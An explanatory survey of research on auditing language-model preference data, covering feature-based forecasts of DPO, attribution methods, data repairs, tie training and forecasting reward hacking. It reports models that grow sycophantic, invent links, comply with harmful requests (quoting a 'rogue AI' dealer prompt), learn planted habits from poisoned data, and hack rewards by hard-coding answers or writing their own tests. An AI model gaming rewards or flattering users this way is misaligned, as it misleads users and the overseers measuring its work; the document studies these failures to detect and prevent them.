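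The fourth step does not use the labels, because if the researchers had grouped pairs by which side a feature favoured, it would be circular to report that the pairs in a group favoured that side. The comparison with the rest of the dataset in the fifth step also removes any general tendency of features to appear more in chosen responses, for instance because those responses are longer.

A second version of the forecast groups prompts that activate similar features, then compares the chosen and rejected responses within each group. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing ordinary requests for advice.

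### What the R² of 0.9 measures

To test the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues gave prompts from Dolci to the model before and after DPO, then ran its answers through the autoencoder. They compared the predicted and observed changes in each group of features. R² was 0.9 for the main version and 0.58 for the prompt-based one. The second figure is lower partly because many prompt groups cover only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

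An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but what it measures is fairly narrow:

- Both sides of the comparison are autoencoder measurements. A high R² doesn't show that the features have the right labels, or that a reader would notice the changes.
- The test prompts came from the training data, so the result may not hold for other prompts.
- The paper's wording suggests that R² is a squared correlation. In that case, it would be just as high if every predicted change were ten times too large.
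- A few groups with large changes can produce a high R² even if the forecasts for hundreds of smaller groups are poor.

Dolci also includes the Olmo 3 pairs in which the chosen response always came from the larger of two Qwen models. A forecast based on these pairs can be accurate simply because DPO makes the policy write more like the larger model. Its accuracy would not show whether anyone prefers the predicted features.

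The figure comes from one model and one dataset, and no other group appears to have reproduced it. Goodfire has a financial interest in the result because it is building the method into Silico, its commercial platform for model developers. Ai2 (2026), the institute that made Dolci and Olmo 3, has described Goodfire's results but reports no tests of its own. The paper also describes its set-up inconsistently. The main text places the autoencoder at layer 24 and the appendix places it at layer 20, and the two list different training texts. However, Dolci and the Olmo checkpoints are public, so other researchers can attempt a replication.

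### What the forecasts found in Dolci

The main forecast was that the models would become less safe, and separate tests confirmed it. After DPO, models with 7 to 70 billion parameters complied with more harmful requests. In some of Dolci's pairs, the chosen response accepts a dangerous request framed as fiction, and the rejected response refuses. One prompt describes a fictional world where real-world ethics don't apply, then asks the model to play a "rogue AI" and find a dealer. However, the models also refused fewer harmless requests after DPO, so part of the change was an improvement.

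The prompt-based version found narrower habits. After DPO, the model praised users who asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics. It included more links in answers on sensitive topics, nearly all of them invented. It also became better at naming the benchmark a question came from. The prompt-based version also found a set of requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. The chosen responses described the scene in detail, and the rejected ones were refusals.

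An auditor would not have listed the fan fiction as a feature to check. The physics result may be more useful, because a general test of sycophancy showed little change after DPO. The new behavior appeared only with one kind of prompt, so averaging over many kinds hid it.

### The planted goblins

Bhalla and colleagues also planted several habits in the training data, including mentioning goblins in explanations. They rewrote about 5% of the responses used for supervised fine-tuning and added new preference pairs for about 5% of the prompts. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to a set of benchmark questions. Several changes to the training greatly reduced the habit.

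The experiment supports Goodfire's claim that its pipeline can fix a known fault, but not its claim that the pipeline can find one. The researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they did not search the poisoned dataset for a suspicious feature. They had a language model write separate texts with and without goblins, and used the average difference in activations to identify the habit. Finding the goblins in the dataset would have been an easy test anyway, since *goblin* would probably be near the top of any keyness list.

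### Behaviours that they could not fully remove

One of the successful methods, reward shaping, subtracts a multiple of a feature's score from the reward, so that a response no longer gets a higher reward for having the feature. The new reward is r − λs, where r is the original reward, s is the feature's score and λ is the strength of the correction. Reversing the sign encourages the feature instead, and Bhalla and colleagues used this to increase refusals of harmful requests. Reward shaping was the most consistent of their methods across the four models, and it kept much of the improvement in general ability from DPO.

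The four narrow habits were harder to remove. Even with the best intervention reported for each, only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and the model still produced more of them than before DPO. Filtering out the fan fiction by searching for its wording did not solve that problem either. The supervised data contained a much larger set of similar stories, so other preference pairs may have reinforced what the model had already learned. Rosser and Lee also report in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* that removing examples of a trait from Olmo's supervised data often had very little effect.

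Overlapping features are another difficulty, because reward shaping works cleanly only if the targeted feature is independent of the others. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model also used less of other kinds, such as tables and emoji. Corrections based on autoencoder features had smaller side effects but also reduced the formatting less overall. One possible reason is that the autoencoder splits bold text into several features, such as one for each markup language, and a correction that targets only some of them misses the rest.

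### Forecasting changes in values

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels forecast broader changes without an autoencoder. They found that safety-related values in Olmo 3 7B Instruct became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during DPO. This result is partial independent support for Goodfire's safety finding, but not for its R².

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a longer account of these experiments, describes an evaluation with 43,960 questions. Each question makes the model choose between two of 265 values, such as "playfulness & humor" and "mental health sensitivity". A language model judges how strongly each answer favours each value, and a Bradley–Terry model turns these judgements into a score for every value.

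For the forecast, the researchers used example responses to find a direction in the model's activations for each value. They then subtracted the rejected response's activations from the chosen one's, measured how far the difference pointed in each value's direction, and averaged over the dataset. For DPO, the predicted and actual changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.741, where 1 would mean that the forecast ranked all the changes correctly.

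The correlation is less informative than the number of values suggests, because the answers that most strongly favour some of those values are consistently refusals. If a model starts to refuse less, those values all fall together, so a forecast that captured only this change could still get much of the ranking right. Sun and colleagues found that most of the change during DPO came from Olmo refusing less, and they think their method is probably detecting that.

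The forecast also gives only a ranking. A positive average for "playfulness & humor" doesn't mean the model will become more playful, because the direction for a value may include something generic that many datasets share. The researchers call their overall results "somewhat inconclusive".

The choice of model affected the forecasts too. The researchers fine-tuned Olmo on faulty code, which weakened some of its safety-related values. A forecast from text embeddings did not predict this, since the prompts looked like ordinary programming questions, but a forecast from Olmo's own activations correlated moderately with the changes. Across the experiments, activations worked better than embeddings for DPO but worse for supervised fine-tuning. An auditor who wants to know what DPO will teach a particular model should therefore use that model's activations where possible, and repeat the analysis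 if the model changes.

Predictions based on even the right model's activations can be wrong. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the chosen responses are safer than the rejected ones, which suggests that training on them will make a model safer. But Olmo became less safe after DPO on this data, probably because the chosen responses were still much less safe than Olmo's own answers would have been. A word count that compares only chosen and rejected responses would also miss this. An auditor can check for it by sampling the model's answers to the same prompts before training and comparing them with the chosen responses.

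## Tracing a learned behaviour to individual pairs and repairing the data

Once tests show that a model has learned an unwanted behaviour, the developer needs to know which preference pairs caused it. Training-data attribution methods estimate this by scoring each training example's contribution to the behaviour. The most convincing way to check the scores is to remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour weakens.

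### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the loss on a validation set would change if one training pair had slightly more weight. For pair i, the formula is

influence(i) = −∇L_valᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the pair's Bradley–Terry loss, and L_val is the loss on the validation pairs. The symbol ∇ denotes a gradient, the list of a loss's slopes with respect to each model parameter. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how those slopes change as the parameters change. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the gradient of the pair's loss, uses H to estimate how far the parameters would move if the pair had more weight, and converts that movement into a change in validation loss. A positive result means that giving the pair more weight would make the model worse on the validation set.

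In the one-number reward model for compliments, which has 240 wins and 160 losses, duplicating a pair that the compliment won would raise the weight w by about 0.004, and duplicating one that it lost would lower w by about 0.006. If every validation pair favours a plain answer over a compliment, all 240 winning pairs get the same positive score. If every validation pair favours the compliment, all the signs reverse. In a model this small, the scores give no more information than a count of discordant pairs. A real reward model uses much more of each response, so the 240 pairs can get different scores.

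A real model also has too many parameters to invert H directly. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaces the inverse with an approximation that needs only products of gradients, and compresses each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. For 100,000 pairs, compression took 11 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds.

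They tested the method on 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, after flipping some labels to imitate biased annotators. In one version they flipped 6.56% of the labels in favour of longer responses, and in another 4.17% in favour of more sycophantic ones. They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each version and checked whether the flipped pairs had the highest influence scores.

Influence scores distinguished flipped pairs from unflipped ones with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. Baselines that used the model's uncertainty or a pair's distance from the validation pairs reached about 0.6. At the same false-positive rate, influence scores also detected more flipped pairs than GPT-4o, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy.

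Min and colleagues don't describe the most obvious baseline for length, ranking pairs by how much longer the chosen response is. The chosen response is longer in every flipped pair. If it is also longer in about half the other pairs, this ranking would have an AUC of roughly 0.75 without using a model. Influence functions are therefore more impressive for sycophancy, which is much harder to count.

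The method also depends on a validation set built for a bias that the auditor already suspects. For length, Min and colleagues used 2,629 pairs in which the better response was concise. For sycophancy, they used 171 pairs in which the better response was helpful and objective. As few as 50 pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. When the validation pairs came from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC was only 0.620. Since influence functions can't suggest which bias to build the validation set for, an auditor could use a keyness audit or learned features to choose one.

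On the original, unflipped labels, people checked the 100 pairs ranked as most harmful using the length validation set. They judged 47 labels wrong, 38 right and 15 too close to call. In 100 random pairs, only 13 labels were wrong. The ranking is useful for choosing which pairs to read, but more than a third of the flagged labels were correct.

### Ranking pairs by differences in activations

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri avoid gradients altogether. They studied OLMo 2 7B, which became more willing during DPO to comply with certain requests that it had previously refused. Their method compares two kinds of activation difference:

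1. For 150 prompts that show the change, run the answers from before and after DPO through the earlier model. Subtract the average activations for the old answer from those for the new one, then average over the prompts. The result is a behaviour vector.
2. For every training pair, run both responses through the same model and subtract the rejected response's average activations from the chosen one's.
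3. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

In most of the pairs at the top, the chosen response complied with a questionable request and the rejected one refused. At the bottom, the labels were reversed. Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data and repeated DPO from the same starting point.

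| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in the behaviour | Effect on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 | 63% | None noticeable |
| Swap the labels of the top 30,000 | 78% | Small decline |
| Remove every pair involving four of the 20 generators | 84% | No significant change |

Removing or swapping pairs also made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests. The last row doesn't show that selecting by generator is more precise, because removing four of the 20 generators would delete about 37% of the pairs if all 20 contributed equally, compared with 8% in the other two rows.

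Once the behaviour vector had been built, scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model that judged each response. The activation ranking worked best of the three when 30,000 pairs were removed, but the other two worked better when the fewest pairs were removed. A simpler method would be to search for pairs in which only the rejected response contains a refusal phrase. Goodfire doesn't report this baseline, but judging by the top-ranked pairs, it might do well.

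The method needs a model that has already been through DPO, whereas a forecast needs only the dataset. It also needs prompts that bring out the behaviour, so it can only explain behaviour that somebody has already noticed. Xiao and Aranguri tried to relax this second requirement by clustering ordinary prompts and training pairs with similar difference vectors. The clusters revealed a general rise in compliance, but the researchers don't claim that clustering alone would have led them to the specific behaviour.

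### Concept Influence and its cheap approximations

A standard influence function often ranks training texts highly because they share words with the test example. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, try to avoid this by replacing the validation loss with the strength of a concept inside the model:

influence(i) = ∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here a(x) is the model's activations for a test prompt x, and v is a direction that represents the concept, such as one feature of a sparse autoencoder. The score estimates how a training example changes the concept's activation. Kowal and colleagues argue that two much cheaper scores are first-order approximations of this one. Their derivation makes four simplifications:

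1. Leave out H⁻¹, as if the training data resisted every change in the parameters equally.
2. Assume that a change to the activations on the training text carries over unchanged to the test prompt. What remains is v multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations.
3. Replace that gradient with the difference between the activations for the training response and for the model's own response to the same prompt. The score is now the *projection difference*.
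4. Drop the model's own response. The score is now the *vector filter*, which measures only how strongly the training response activates the concept.

For 1,000 examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds, the projection difference took 142 and the vector filter took 57. For preference pairs, it would be natural for step 3 to subtract the rejected response instead of the model's own response. This would give Goodfire's ranking, apart from the scaling that cosine similarity adds.

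The derivation explains why the projection scores might work, but it does not limit the errors from the second and third steps. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on single responses, half of them harmless and half containing faults such as bad medical advice, then removed the highest-scoring examples. The full gradient method worked best at reducing a general tendency towards malicious answers. The projection scores were competitive when the training topic was close to the test questions, but filtering with them sometimes failed completely when the faulty examples were mistakes in mathematics. Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend gradients when training and test material differ greatly, and projections when they are similar.

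### When removing the data does not help

Rosser and Lee tried four families of attribution methods, including probes, language model judges and gradients, to find the training examples behind seven broad behaviours, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They used a smaller version of Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning, with about 25,000 examples. For most of the behaviours, removing the 10% or 25% of examples ranked highest by the methods reduced the behaviour no more than removing the same number at random.

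Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word like "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Stripping every bold marker from the training texts didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text either. This is discouraging for word-based audits, because bold markers are about the easiest feature to find and delete.

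The methods did work in a control experiment where half of the training examples gave risky financial advice. Training on all the data made 18.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Removing half the data at random reduced this to 13.9%. Using a probe to choose which half to remove reduced it to 2.7%, and using a language model judge reduced it to zero.

Rosser and Lee suspect that Olmo had already learned most of these behaviours as part of a general assistant persona, and that almost any fine-tuning brings out that persona. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the behaviours, though some less strongly. Refusal was the exception, because it didn't increase after training on code, and removing the examples that taught it did reduce it.

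Earlier training can't explain every failure. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues measured how often Olmo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer after the user objected. The rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after it. They ranked the training pairs with Goodfire's activation method and removed up to 60,000 of about 260,000, but this had little effect.

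The pairs contained almost nothing that resembled the behaviour. Only 4% had more than one turn, and a search found 11 in which a user corrected a fact. Agreement with the user was slightly less common in chosen responses (5.9%) than in rejected ones (6.4%). When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that response was chosen 10.6% of the time. An auditor who counted agreement would have wrongly expected the data to reduce sycophancy.

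The cause seems to have been the choice of generators. Half of the dataset consists of the Olmo 3 pairs, in which the preferred response always comes from the larger of two Qwen models, and that model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of generators. The logarithm of the ratio of the two generators' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. The trained model's rate was 35% with the original labels on the Qwen pairs and 0.6% with all the labels reversed. An auditor could therefore have spotted the risk by testing the generators, even though it wasn't visible in the text of the pairs.

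Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, attribute more of the sycophancy to earlier training stages. Across three open model families and three sycophancy tests, the models' scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Olmo 3's score rose only about three points during DPO on a test in which users pressed their objections with up to four escalating arguments. Blank and colleagues used a single objection and different questions, so the two results can both be right. A developer should measure the behaviour before and after preference training, using the test that matters for the product, before paying to repair the pairs.

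### Confounds in online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning trains a model on responses it has just written, called rollouts. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduced BehaviorTrace, a set of tests for attribution in this setting. Nautiyal planted a behaviour in a model with 1.5 billion parameters by giving extra reward to some early rollouts that contained a nonsense word. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rewarded rollouts weakened the behaviour in all three training runs, and removing random ones had no effect. Because the responsible rollouts were known, Nautiyal could test whether gradient methods found them.

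Within the steps where the model was learning, every method was close to chance at finding the examples responsible for the behaviour. Across all steps, the gradient rankings found them at more than four times the rate expected by chance. But ranking by gradient size alone, with no information about the behaviour, was 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance and matched or beat the best targeted method in two of the three runs. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing from them when they all earn the same reward. The extra reward made the responses' rewards differ, which also produced larger gradients.

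Comparing individual rollouts revealed another confound. By then nearly every response contained the nonsense word, so a response without it was unusual for the model. The average probability that the model gave to a response's tokens predicted the word's presence at least as well as the gradient methods did. After Nautiyal controlled for this, the results changed from run to run. For one model, the AUC fell from 0.624 to 0.526 when Nautiyal resampled the responses.

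The planted word is an artificial behaviour, and Nautiyal notes that the effect of gradient size may differ under DPO. The warning still applies to preference data, because a pair that the reward model gets badly wrong has a large gradient whatever its topic. An attribution method should have to beat a ranking by loss or gradient size across several training runs.

### What differs between the settings

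| Study | Training | Source of the behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | DPO | Many pairs that reward compliance | Removing 8% of pairs cut it by 63% |
| Rosser and Lee, control | Supervised | A known half of the data | The best method eliminated it |
| Rosser and Lee, broad behaviours | Supervised | Probably earlier training | Mostly no better than random removal |
| Blank and colleagues | DPO | Generator differences across the dataset | Removing 60,000 pairs had little effect |
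| Nautiyal | GRPO | Known early rollouts | Gradients did not reliably find them |

Removing examples works when only a limited set of them teaches the behaviour. It fails if the model already had the behaviour or if thousands of pairs each contribute a little. The two successes with unpoisoned data both concern refusal, which has a distinctive vocabulary, so a word count would probably have found many of the same examples.

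The BehaviorTrace result failed in a different way. The cause was concentrated and removing it worked, but the rankings mostly measured something else.

### Choosing a repair

An auditor who has found a spurious feature can drop pairs, relabel them, swap their labels, reweight them or balance the dataset. In the compliment example, several of these remove the imbalance equally well. Dropping 80 of the 240 pairs in which the response with the compliment was preferred leaves 160 against 160. Swapping the labels of 40 gives 200 against 200. Weighting all 240 by two-thirds has the same effect as dropping 80. In the one-number model, each repair reduces w to zero, but their other effects on the data differ.

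Dropping a pair makes sense when its correct label is unclear, and it can't introduce a false label. But it also removes anything else the model could have learned from that pair, and it does little when the cause of the behaviour is spread across many pairs.

**Relabelling** means asking someone to judge the pair again. It costs the most per pair but is the best choice for a short list of suspicious pairs, especially if the new annotators have better instructions than the original annotators had.

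**Swapping** reverses a pair's preference label without checking which response is better. It had the largest effect per pair in Goodfire's experiment, and swapping refusal pairs also worked in Movva and colleagues' test. For the 100 pairs that Min and colleagues checked, however, it would correct 47 labels and make 38 wrong. Swapping all 240 compliment pairs would make the response with the compliment the rejected one every time, so the model would learn to penalise compliments. Reversing all the Qwen labels nearly eliminated sycophantic agreement, but it also trained the model to prefer the answers of a much weaker model.

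**Reweighting** keeps every pair and changes how much each one counts. *Patterning in Practice* estimated how each of 74,508 Skywork pairs affected a reward model's losses on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies length and formatting separately from correctness. It then calculated weights to make the model less dependent on style. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% where style pointed to the wrong answer, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where it pointed to the right one. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Weights based only on length did much worse.

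As a side effect, those weights reduced accuracy by 44 points on safety prompts that the model should answer, in cases where style favoured the right answer. The researchers traced most of this drop to a small class of pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. Penalising length had presumably made short refusals look better. About 5% of the weights were negative, and the researchers swapped the labels for those pairs. The experiment used RM-Bench both to calculate the weights and to measure the improvement, so the gain may be smaller on other data.

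Another approach adjusts only the pairs whose labels conflict with the model's own ranking. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a policy trained this way with 10 to 30% of labels flipped was preferred to one trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. The approach is promising for scattered errors but less suitable for a spurious feature, because a model that has learned to favour compliments will rank the responsible pairs as their labels do, leaving those pairs unadjusted.

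**Balancing** changes the proportions of different kinds of pair without changing their labels. It is the most direct response to a keyness finding because the auditor already has the discordant counts. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) balances for length by sampling to even out the pairs that favour longer and shorter responses. It also adds a length penalty during reward-model training.

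An even split isn't always the right target. If answers with compliments are also more often correct, forcing them to win half the time teaches the model to penalise compliments among equally correct answers. The auditor should therefore balance within strata, such as pairs whose answers are equally correct. The same problem arises with agreement with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in HH-RLHF the chosen response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, but much of that gap came from users who were right. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A blanket penalty on agreement would punish correct answers, so the paper recommends reweighting by whether the user's claim is valid.

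For most spurious features that can be clearly counted, the best first choice is to balance the data within strata and relabel the pairs that look most suspicious. If the difference comes from the generators, it is better to collect new pairs from models that behave similarly with respect to the feature.

### Running the audit again

Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty on response length. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels.

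They also prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful repair from one that moved the problem elsewhere. The same repaired reward model can have different effects on different policies, because each policy writes different responses. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed had reported enough evidence to rule this out. The second audit therefore has to include a policy:

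1. Recount all the features in the repaired data, including those that passed the first time, with the same strata and the same correction for the number of candidates.
2. Retrain with several random seeds. Train a control on data with the same number of random pairs dropped, swapped or reweighted.
3. Repeat the counterfactual edits on the new reward model and compare its preferences with people's. A preference of zero is the wrong target for a feature that people sometimes value.
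4. Optimize at least two different starting models against the new reward, using best-of-N sampling or a short run of reinforcement learning. Measure accuracy, length, expressed confidence and sycophancy in their answers. After DPO, measure the trained policy directly.

The second audit needs its own held-out pairs, and these should have new human judgements. On labels from the original annotators, a model would score higher for keeping the bias that the repair was meant to remove.

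## Which approach predicts reward hacking better

Repairing a dataset after training has gone wrong requires at least one more training run. A forecast made from the data alone would avoid that run, but it would have to predict correctly which feature the policy will exploit, whether the policy's use of that feature will rise or fall, by how much, and when in training.

A count of discordant pairs gives an answer to the first three questions. It identifies a feature, the side that wins more often gives the direction, and the margin gives a guess at the size. These answers are good only if the weight that a model learns for a feature follows from the counts and the policy's behaviour follows from that weight.

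### From label counts to a learned weight

With a single feature, the weight follows exactly from the counts, as it did for the compliment that won 240 pairs and lost 160. With several features it also depends on how they vary together. Moya and colleagues worked out where the weights settle in their simplified DPO model, using an approximation that holds while score differences are small. For one feature that bears on quality, such as accuracy, and one spurious feature, the spurious feature's weight is proportional to

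μₛ × Σ_cc − μ_c × Σ_sc

Here μₛ is the average difference between chosen and rejected responses in the spurious feature, and μ_c is the average difference in accuracy. Σ_cc is the average squared difference in accuracy, and Σ_sc is the average product of the two differences.

μₛ is the difference in proportions that an auditor already calculates, and Moya and colleagues call its effect *mean spurious bias*. They call the effect of Σ_sc *leakage*, because weight that should go to accuracy goes to a feature that varies with it.

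If Σ_sc is zero, the counts are enough to predict the settled weight. For a feature that each response either has or lacks, this weight is about 2(C − R)/(C + R), where C and R are the two discordant counts. The praise phrase, with counts of 400 and 200, gets 0.67, close to the exact value of ln 2, or 0.69. The weight's initial growth rate depends on the difference in proportions, but its final value depends on the win rate among discordant pairs. A rare feature with a high win rate may therefore matter little in a short training run but a lot in a long one.

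Leakage can give weight to a feature even if the feature appears equally often in chosen and rejected responses. Suppose exactly one response in each of 1,000 pairs contains a table. The responses differ in accuracy by one point in 500 pairs and by three points in the other 500. Annotators ignore the tables and choose the more accurate response 90% of the time, regardless of the size of the gap. The more accurate response has the table in 25% of the one-point pairs and 75% of the three-point pairs. Responses with tables then win 150 of the one-point pairs and 350 of the three-point pairs, which is exactly half overall, so McNemar's statistic is zero.

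No annotator minded tables, but a Bradley–Terry regression on accuracy and tables gives tables a weight of −0.48, compared with 1.03 for each point of accuracy. The regression assumes a three-point accuracy gap affects the choice much more than a one-point gap, whereas the annotators treated both alike. When the gap is wide, the more accurate response tends to have a table, so a penalty on tables corrects part of this error. As a result, when two answers are equally accurate, the fitted reward is higher for the one without a table.

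Keyness can also flag a feature that a reward model ignores. Suppose the log odds of winning are exactly proportional to the accuracy gap, and tables usually appear in the more accurate answer. Answers with tables will win well over half of their discordant pairs, so tables will rank high in keyness. But a reward model that can measure accuracy will give tables no weight, because the two terms in the formula cancel. Under Moya and colleagues' theorem, the weight is only "generically" nonzero, so this case is possible.

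Accuracy is hard to judge from text alone, so real reward models probably fall between these cases. Where a model can't detect accuracy, it will reward the visible features that accompany it. The table count by itself doesn't distinguish these possibilities. A regression can, but only if the auditor has a measure of correctness and thinks to include it.

### From a weight to behaviour

Shapira and colleagues give an exact condition for a feature to spread in their idealised policy, which multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(k·r). If a share p of the starting model's responses have the feature, the share changes by

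p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(k·r) among responses with the feature, m₀ is the average among those without it, and Z is the average over all responses. The feature spreads if m₁ is larger than m₀. It can't spread far if the starting model almost never produces it, or if nearly every response already has it.

When k is small, this amounts to comparing average rewards. When k is large, the highest-scoring responses dominate, so a feature can become more common even if its average reward is lower. For example, suppose that on some prompts 20% of responses agree with a user's mistake and the rest correct it. Corrections all have a reward of 1. Of the agreeing responses, 90% have a reward of 0, and the other 10% are charming and have a reward of 3. Agreement has the lower average reward, at 0.3, and its share falls to 17% at k = 0.5 but rises to 58% at k = 2.

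For weak optimization, Shapira and colleagues also trace the condition back to the annotators. For every possible pairing of an agreeing response with a correcting one, they consider the log odds that annotators would prefer the agreeing response. If a Bradley–Terry model fits the annotators' preferences, agreement has the higher average reward exactly when the average of these log odds is positive.

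A count of wins averages probabilities instead of log odds, which can give the opposite sign. If agreement wins 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairings and 1% of the time in the rest, it wins 54% overall, but its average log odds are −0.09, so the policy would agree less. An auditor would need several judgements of the same pair to detect this, and most datasets have only one.

The guarantee is also weaker when the reward model fits imperfectly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap in average reward is at least the average log odds minus ε/[δ(1 − δ)], where ε is the reward model's average error on the preference probabilities and every probability is at least δ away from 0 and 1. With an error of five percentage points and δ = 0.1, the subtracted term is 0.56. A 60–40 preference has log odds of only 0.41, so the theorem would not guarantee even the direction of the gap.

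Their best-of-N experiment is good evidence for the link from reward to behaviour, but it doesn't test predictions made from preference labels, because they measured the reward gap by using a reward model to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt. They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt labels the responses, because that person may believe the mistaken claim in it. Arena and Compar:IA collect votes this way, so an auditor could check the conjecture by comparing those votes with labels from independent annotators.

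The link from labels to reward is probably the weaker one, because the reward model in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* gave higher scores to responses with features that people slightly disliked.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues' theory also suggests a remedy that doesn't require a correct forecast. Tie training adds pairs of equally good responses, called ties, to the preference data and randomly picks one response in each pair to label as "chosen". If the model's scores for the two responses differ by m, the average loss over both possible labels is −½[ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)]. This loss is smallest when m = 0, where it is 0.69, and rises to 0.81 when m = 1, so training pushes the two scores together. Because the responses are equally good, the model can bring their scores together only by relying less on the irrelevant features that differ between them.

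Moya and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.2 1B to choose between two hotels. Attributes such as price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details, such as the building's age and lobby size, had a 0.99 correlation with the better choice during training.

| Training data | Same correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
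| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the research, describes a separate experiment suggesting that the extra data alone did not cause the improvement. A small neural network's accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed near 25% as the number of ordinary pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000, but reached about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data.

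The post argues that tie training can weaken features that nobody has named, if the tied responses differ in them. This would be an advantage over any method that starts from a list of features, but equally good responses are hard to find. A commenter asked what happens if annotators can judge only how good a response looks after careful inspection. According to the reply, tie training can't improve on that judgement, but it can still reduce reliance on what looks good at a glance.

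Ties can also be used to measure a model's reliance on spurious features, since any score difference on a true tie must come from something irrelevant. A follow-up by Moya and colleagues selects the ties with the largest score differences, which requires only running the model on both responses. These ties reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ties did. An auditor could also use the higher-scoring responses in ties as the target corpus and the lower-scoring ones as the reference. Keyness would then suggest which words are associated with the model's unjustified preferences, regardless of the original labels.

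### When hacking begins

None of these formulas contains a training step. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to forecast when reward hacking becomes dominant, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the policy's sampled answers are hacks. They used reinforcement learning on coding problems with one of two loopholes: the model could either supply its own tests or write a program that handled only the examples in the prompt.

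The simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else for each prompt, without representing the network. It estimates the initial probabilities from samples of the untrained policy. At each step, it draws simulated answers to the scheduled prompts, then adjusts the probabilities for every prompt using effects estimated from earlier training runs. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a range of steps at which hacking is likely to start.

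Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to forecast when hacking would start in eight unseen training set-ups for a model with 4 billion. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3%, and its rank correlation with the real order was 0.85. Predicting from five real runs of the same set-up was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. Hacking evidently starts at quite different times even when only the random seed changes.

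A higher initial rate of hacking did not reliably mean an earlier onset. Prompt order, learning rate and the number of answers sampled per prompt all changed the timing, even with the same starting policy. Four prompt orders chosen with the simulator's help delayed hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary ones. Counting preference pairs could not predict these effects, because the same pairs can be used in any of these set-ups.

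Initial frequency was also a poor predictor of which hack would eventually dominate. In the version with visible examples, programs that passed those examples but were simply wrong were fairly common at first. Programs with hard-coded answers started out much rarer but became dominant.

To forecast a hack, the simulator needs earlier runs on the same pool of prompts and a detector for that hack, so it can't discover an unknown one. The rewards came from tests, and nobody appears to have tried the method with a reward model trained on preference pairs.

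### Exploits that appear during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used two preference-based reward models, one for clinical counselling and one for short stories. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model against each for 200 steps. The reward kept rising, but quality on separate benchmarks rose and then fell. For counselling, the score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.39.

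By the end of training, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start. Nearly every story contained the word *galactic*, whatever the prompt. These patterns also spread to the model's written reasoning, which the reward model did not score. The share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the story prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

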